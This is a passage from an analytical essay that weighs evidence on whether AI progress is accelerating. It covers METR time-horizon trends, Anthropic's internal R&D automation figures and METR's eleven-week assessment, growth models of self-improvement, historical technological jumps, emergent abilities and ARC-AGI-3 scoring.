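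If the horizon had instead doubled every seven months after Opus 4.5, it would have been under 18 hours by November 2026. In January Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A working week, about 40 hours, is near the fast end of that range, which already allowed for some acceleration. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

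### Work that a computer can't check

The November update also included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models still made some progress at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is a little hard to reconcile with none of the tests being useful. Two verbal ratings also can't show whether progress is speeding up. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

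Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though two were at the top of its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for real work is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes.

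A gap this large is a good reason not to judge what AI can do in an office by its benchmark horizon. But the two horizons could still be growing at the same pace. If both double every four months, a horizon 133 times shorter is about seven doublings behind, or a little over two years.

Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this continued, it would be strong evidence that the acceleration is confined to tasks that are easy to check. But four months at one company is a short record. Employees also probably give AI harder work as it improves, so its success rate on tasks of a given length could stay low even as the models got better.

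### The newest models

In spring 2026 some people suspected that a second acceleration had begun. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared soon after Claude Opus 4.6 and was clearly more capable. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos was about six months ahead after only two months, but that outside estimates of its score on the original index put it roughly on trend.

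A commenter pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's scores converted to the other scale. If so, Mythos was well ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models but about level with the industry-wide trend. That is what would happen if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

Todd also thought Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. A company can't increase compute that much with every model. He thought catching up and extra compute were the most likely explanations, but he couldn't rule out a lasting acceleration.

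By November there was more evidence of faster progress on the original index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best score would have reached about 169 fifteen months later, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly four months ahead. At the older pace of 8 points a year, the best score would have been only 160.

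Anthropic's own index, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), rose faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw the graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the scores quite well. In December Anthropic revealed a score of 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that this gain was about the same as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and a commenter replied that it was on trend. Progress seemed to be continuing at the newer, faster pace without accelerating further.

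Perplexity is a more basic measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures break trend, while Epoch AI's index and METR's own index do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. A model might have become unusually good at predicting text but gained less than earlier models from thinking at length. Its benchmark scores could then look ordinary even though one part of AI development had sped up.

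### Why curves alone rarely decide

Even with perfect measurements, growth curves can look almost the same for years and then diverge widely. In the earlier growth equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, suppose A starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate that would double it in a year. If r is 1, A keeps doubling every year, but if r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before.

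| Years from the start | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 370 |
| 7.2 | 150 | infinite |

The curves differ by only about 5 percent after one year and by a factor of 1.8 after three. Even the three-year gap would fit within the uncertainty about a single model, since the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. Many models together give a more precise estimate of the trend than one does, but the forecaster doesn't know the starting rate either. An exponential that doubles about every ten months would stay within about 7 percent of the second curve for the first two years. By year five it would have reached about 58, compared with 370 for the second curve.

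The same thing happens with METR's real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the scores from the January task set. On a logarithmic scale, they were a straight line, a quadratic that bent upwards, a power law that could bend either way, and an S-curve that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The forecasts below, with 95 percent ranges in brackets, are for a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take a person a month and on tasks that take a person 125 years. Some forecasters associate the longer length with fully automated programming.

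| Shape | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

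The author also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. The estimated date stayed close to the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would fit the earlier models badly. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but none matched a visible kink in the trend. The kink lends some support to Epoch AI's two lines and makes a single smooth acceleration since 2019 look less plausible, though it can't show whether the newer trend is itself bending.

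Another argument in the essay, about 80 percent success, shows how uncertain the horizons are. The author calculated that METR's figures were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model but treated tasks without measured human times differently, and got figures twice as long as METR's. The statistician recalled hearing that, where METR had both an estimate and a measured time for a task, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three. Even the author's tenfold correction would delay the forecasts by less than two years.

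A total can also grow faster each year when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, $190 billion and $1,270 billion over three years. Its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

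### The views under strain

The evidence counts most strongly against the S-curve in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which puts the fastest growth in June 2025. Within a year of Opus 4.5, the best time horizon rose from about five hours to about a working week, so it gained far more hours after the supposed peak than in all the years before.

Strict trend extrapolation also has a problem, because a doubling every seven months no longer describes recent progress. A forecaster can still expect a constant pace from now on by treating the 2024 change in pace as a one-time event. The evidence also counts somewhat against the temporary-surge view, though the slowdown it predicts could still happen by the end of 2027.

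People who expect AI to speed up its own development can cite the latest scores on Epoch AI's index. But that feedback loop should make the pace keep rising, and so far two steady trends fit most of the record about as well as a continually rising pace does. The measurements have even less bearing on the views of Yudkowsky and Byrnes, who expect the decisive change to come from elsewhere, or on Narayanan's claim about how slowly the economy will adapt.

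More releases would help distinguish a one-off step from a lasting acceleration. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and a new model is 5 points above that trend. If this was a single step, later models should stay about 5 points above the old trend. If the pace has risen to 20 points a year, the gap should grow to 10 points after one year and 15 after two. If AI research is speeding itself up, the gap should grow by more each year. Seeing several companies' models above the old trend would be especially informative, since one company might only be catching up.

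Companies could settle part of the question sooner by publishing how much training compute each model used. If a model is ahead of trend only because it used five times the usual compute, the extra progress came from spending. Another clue, already visible to outsiders, is the price of computing. It used to fall by about 30 percent a year as chips improved, but Todd found that it had risen by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. If AI workers are becoming much more valuable, companies should be willing to pay more and more for the chips that run them. A temporary rush to use new coding tools would also raise prices, but they should start falling again once the supply of chips catches up.

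## Is AI taking over AI research?

Benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't show how much of the development work AI has taken over. Almost all the evidence for that comes from inside a few companies, and Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures.

### What the companies' figures count

Chan and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's figures. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

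The first figure counts code that the company accepted, regardless of who had the idea. An engineer who spends a morning deciding what to build, then has Claude write it in ten minutes, adds nothing to the human share. The second figure is closer to what belongs in the state column of the table, because it covers work for which people supply only the broad direction. It still isn't quite the share of tasks in the old job. If the total is all the work Anthropic does now, it includes work nobody would have bothered to do in 2024, and AI probably does a lot of that.

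Chan and colleagues also quote vaguer statements from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that it uses agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says that its staff use AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". These statements describe how widely people use AI, and even a researcher who asks a chatbot one question a day counts as using it.

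Even Anthropic's 26 percent isn't enough by itself to produce a large speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the old work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any further speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent.

The figure is more striking because it rose so quickly, from 1 to 26 percent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and got Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the two points reaches 100 percent in about November 2027, while an S-curve through them passes 90 percent in January 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much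 harder than the first.

The evidence is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But in some situations, AI systems can predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, a kind of judgment people usually expect to automate last.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work by themselves for longer.

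This fits the other figure only if AI's share of the code was well above 80 percent. If an engineer used to merge one unit of code a day and now merges eight, of which AI writes exactly 80 percent, the engineer still writes 1.6 units by hand, which is more than before. AI has to write at least 87.5 percent for the engineer to write no more than before.

Anthropic says that eightfold is almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. The dispute is over how big an overstatement it is. A standard economic model gives a first guess. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that

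research = code^½ × other work^½

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If writing code was only a third of the job, as Narayanan estimates for software work, the exponent is a third and research doubles.

The model assumes that code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Suppose instead that all research needs code and other work in a fixed proportion. If AI reduced coding time to zero, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could do twice as much other work, and they would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either code can replace some of the other work, or much of the new code has little value.

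There are good reasons to suspect the second. AI tends to use more lines to do the same job, and when code takes less effort to produce, people are tempted to build things they would never have written by hand. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers' completed tasks contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as it used to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the first version of the model gives 2.1 times as much research. If half of the remaining code is barely useful, that falls to about 1.5 times. Anthropic could narrow this range by sampling old and new code, removing every line that does nothing, and comparing what is left.

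Faster researchers also don't speed up progress by the same amount, because they need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Without extra compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make software progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Writing eight times as much code is therefore compatible with progressing less than twice as fast, even without adjusting for wordy code.

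### Why not just ask the researchers?

METR's trial is better known for finding that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower, although they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers the trial, which randomly assigned the developers' tasks to be done with or without AI.

The slowdown result is out of date. METR has collected more data on developers, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents as evidence on how AI accelerates them. But people who were wrong about the direction of the effect in 2025 could still be wrong about its size today.

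This matters because much of the evidence is people's own estimates. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum user quotes a thread about figures from November 2025, when Anthropic's heaviest AI users estimated that AI sped up their work by a median of 2 times and an average of more than 3 times. The discussion was sceptical, partly because of METR's trial. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The review criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that calibrated answers are generally hard to get.

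*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Taking this number literally would be unwise. The rise from 2 or 3 to 12 is somewhat more informative, because people who always overestimate by the same factor would still get the trend right. But that comparison is also unreliable, since the two groups of staff may not be the same.

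### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave METR free use of its models for the work.

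METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

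The earlier period already included most of the acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, so this doubling would come on top of it.

Mowshowitz points out that the results from the public models alone could be explained by a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the slope. Including internal models that Anthropic hadn't released makes that explanation hard to defend, and it raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

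When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case some of the recent progress is only the scores catching up with the models' real ability, and 1.4 may be nearer the truth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and favour 1.9. It is hard to tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

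Another serious limitation of the assessment, which more data analysis by outsiders won't fix, is that Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it disclosed which findings depended on redacted evidence. It also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either.

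A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. In its favour, Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was higher.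 METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

"Less than two" was literally correct, but it gave readers a worse idea of the situation than "about two" would have.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, then by simple subtraction AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic without AI would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

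Chan and Huamani (2026) add in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, which removes the most obvious alternative to AI. But METR's positive reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't examine how it went from ruling out training compute to concluding that the cause was mostly AI.

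Tadepalli thinks METR overstates AI's contribution to the acceleration. Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause, research compute, which companies use to test ideas, could still be one. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, companies have a strong incentive to buy more research compute, since the ideas would otherwise wait to be tested. Counting that extra compute as a separate cause reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

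The exponents in Greenblatt's model show roughly why. If AI triples research labour and Anthropic also triples its research compute, software progress becomes three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of that speedup and compute for 45 percent. Without the extra compute, progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also caused the purchase, and METR's 80 percent could be right in that sense. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what happens next. A company can't keep increasing its research compute faster than the world's chip supply grows, so the speed-up from buying chips has a limit that the speed-up from AI may not share.

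### Why a doubled pace could fade

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work researchers do. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes a threefold gain every year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which would normally take three years. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

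Better algorithms depend on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because Anthropic has been progressing quickly for several months and has already used up some of the easier ideas. She calls the number very uncertain. If research compute also grew, as Tadepalli argues, labour would need to rise less.

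Her last adjustment matters most for takeoff. Faster progress makes ideas harder to find sooner, so a fixed amount of help from AI can't maintain the faster pace. The growth equation used for the self-improvement views shows this. If we ignore compute and set λ to 1 and β to 0.5, software doubles once a year when the number of human researchers grows by 41 percent a year. If AI then suddenly doubles the amount of research everyone does, software starts doubling twice a year, but each doubling makes the next one harder, and hiring can offset only half of the added difficulty.

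| Years at the doubled pace | How much AI must multiply human research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 |

If AI's help stayed at a factor of 2, the pace would gradually fall back towards one doubling a year. The company would end up two years ahead of the old trend, but its lead wouldn't keep growing.

So a full year at double the old pace is better evidence of a growing contribution from AI than it first appears, as long as extra research compute doesn't explain it. But it isn't evidence that the loop has reached the threshold where it can sustain itself without extra hiring or compute. Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains hadn't yet reached that threshold, though the newest systems were probably approaching it.

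Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation would produce superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a sceptic would most want to read. METR also understood that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this might change soon.

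The evidence on the state of AI research favours the directional views, at least at Anthropic. AI's share of the work has risen on every published measure. Someone who holds a steady view would expect it to level off at some point, but nothing yet shows that happening. Still, a rise from 1 to 26 percent doesn't show that the share will reach 100. Someone who thinks people will always have to choose the research questions can accept all of Anthropic's figures, because the company's engineers still direct and review Claude's work.

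### Telling a one-time gain from a loop

Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the company's policy, according to Cotra, the threshold is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

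A threshold like this is useful as a warning, but a one-time gain could reach it as easily as a feedback loop could. The table above starts at double the old pace whether AI's help then grows or stays constant.

To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how AI's help changes from one model to the next. A company could measure this by giving researchers the same set of tasks with each new model, randomly assigning each researcher the new model or the old one. METR's trial suggests timing the work rather than asking people how much faster they feel. If three successive models, each an equal step better on benchmarks, sped up research by factors of 4, 4.5 and 4.7, each would be adding less than the last. If the factors were 4, 6 and 9, the speedup would be growing by 50% with each model, and the question would be whether that was enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new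 ideas.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. An analyst could use those figures to test Tadepalli's argument. Extra compute couldn't explain the faster improvement if algorithms kept improving at double the old rate while research compute grew no faster than before. But if improvement sped up only when growth in research compute did, AI's own contribution would be smaller than METR guessed.

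Companies are unlikely to publish all this, since rivals could learn a lot from how a laboratory divides its compute. Existing reporting rules don't require it either. Chan and colleagues say that the rules either don't adequately cover how a company uses AI in its own research or don't specify which indicators it should report. They propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors, so that not every figure would have to be made public. METR did a voluntary version of this at one company, Anthropic, for eleven weeks. Repeating it after each major model would show whether the factor of 1.9 was rising, steady or falling, even if most of the evidence stayed secret.

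## Do capabilities jump, and are new methods new causes?

The pace of progress can double, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, without any one model being far ahead of the last. Progress can also jump once and then continue at the old pace. People who expect a sudden takeoff mostly expect a jump, and usually expect a new kind of cause to produce it. The history of technology includes jumps with and without new causes.

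### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looks at jumps in the history of technology. It uses Katja Grace's measure, which gives the size of a jump as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it equalled. The researchers called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

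They studied 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Fifteen had at least one large jump, but many of these came from short or messy records. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

On average, a trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1 percent over a decade. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps.

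This base rate is hard to apply to AI because people track so many measures of it. If they followed 100 unrelated measures for ten years, the base rate would imply a 63 percent chance of at least one large jump. A jump on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that general ability will jump.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a very high bar in a fast-moving field. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would have been about 17 doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 70 working years. An overnight jump from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year would be only about three years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts would not count this even as a moderate jump, because it requires at least ten years of progress at once. The base rate is a decent reason to doubt an overnight leap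 far beyond human ability, but it doesn't cover smaller jumps that would still matter a lot.

So far, no model has stayed ahead for long on a general measure. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The longest lead since then was just over three months, held by OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. A model ten years ahead of trend would have led for much longer, unless rivals could copy it very quickly.

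### Why the jumps happened

The first transatlantic flight was a jump in speed that came from gradual progress. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but couldn't cross an ocean. Planes got faster and flew further each year, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. In 1919 a plane made the crossing about four times faster than the best ships. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump, which came with intercontinental missiles, by watching the speed of rockets.

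Nuclear weapons are a better example of a new cause. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because they released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used. They also needed a critical mass of material and enormous spending, so the new cause coincided with a threshold and a surge of investment.

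Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in broader measures. For example, nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to get a given amount of explosive power. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth had been hyperbolic.

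Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

The study covered two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and image recognition, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. A neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition competition in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, but it was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. An important new method therefore doesn't have to produce a large jump.

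### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to provide better examples. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On three-digit addition and subtraction, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about that size.

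A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p⁵. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 takes the score from almost nothing to 3 percent, and raising it to 0.8 takes the score to 33 percent. A score that counts correct digits would show steady improvement.

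"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, and the jump in performance between smaller and larger models disappeared. When tested on many more questions, even the smaller models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

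This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks on which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including translation between French and English.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that both sides were partly right. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times on tasks such as adding long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in their training and a group that mostly couldn't. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it. But the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A company that trains only one model of each size would instead see a sudden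 jump, partly by luck.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied copies of small language models, with up to 410 million parameters, saved throughout training. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, just as the model learned which earlier words to pay attention to. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably.

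So some jumps are real, at least for narrow skills in small models. General ability could still rise smoothly. If a model needs thousands of skills and each appears suddenly at a different time, the average will hardly show the jumps. For general ability to jump, many skills would have to arrive together, as Yudkowsky's idea of a core of intelligence implies, or one missing skill would have to hold back all the others. These experiments didn't test either possibility.

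### Fifty steps in a row

Gradual improvement can also produce sudden success on a long task. If an AI has to get 50 steps right in a row, each with probability p, its chance of finishing is p⁵⁰. The last column of the table uses a related formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which gives the task length at which success falls to 50 percent as ln(0.5)/ln(p).

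| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

In a task of 50 steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent turns near-certain failure into success more often than not. How sudden this looks depends on how long the improvement takes. If the error rate per step starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5 percent to 8, 28, 53 and then 73 percent over four years. If a single new model cuts errors tenfold, most of that change happens at once. In both cases, someone who had measured the reliability of single steps could have predicted the change.

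The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard and that the AI never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models by giving them a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total. The models had all the information they needed, but their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Seeing earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on reasoning models.

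Correcting mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If a model that gets 90 percent of steps right starts finding and fixing nine out of ten of its errors, it ends up with 99 percent of steps right. Its chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right then rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent, even though it is no better at doing a step the first time.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent.

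Part of this rise comes from the scoring rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A model could therefore finish every game and still score 1 percent. But the early models also played badly. OpenAI says its GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4 percent, could barely play the games.

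The software that connects a model to the games matters even more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, its record of the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to the model.

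Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent also needed an adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored about 70 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the scores from March. In between, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 about 30 percent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent. Progress was extraordinarily fast, but it came in several steps rather than a single jump.

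ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "step-function change". Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. A small improvement in understanding could therefore turn a failed game into a nearly perfect score.

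Memory also seems to have been a large part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 96.7 percent on the adapted setup even at the no-reasoning setting.

### Breaking into simulated networks

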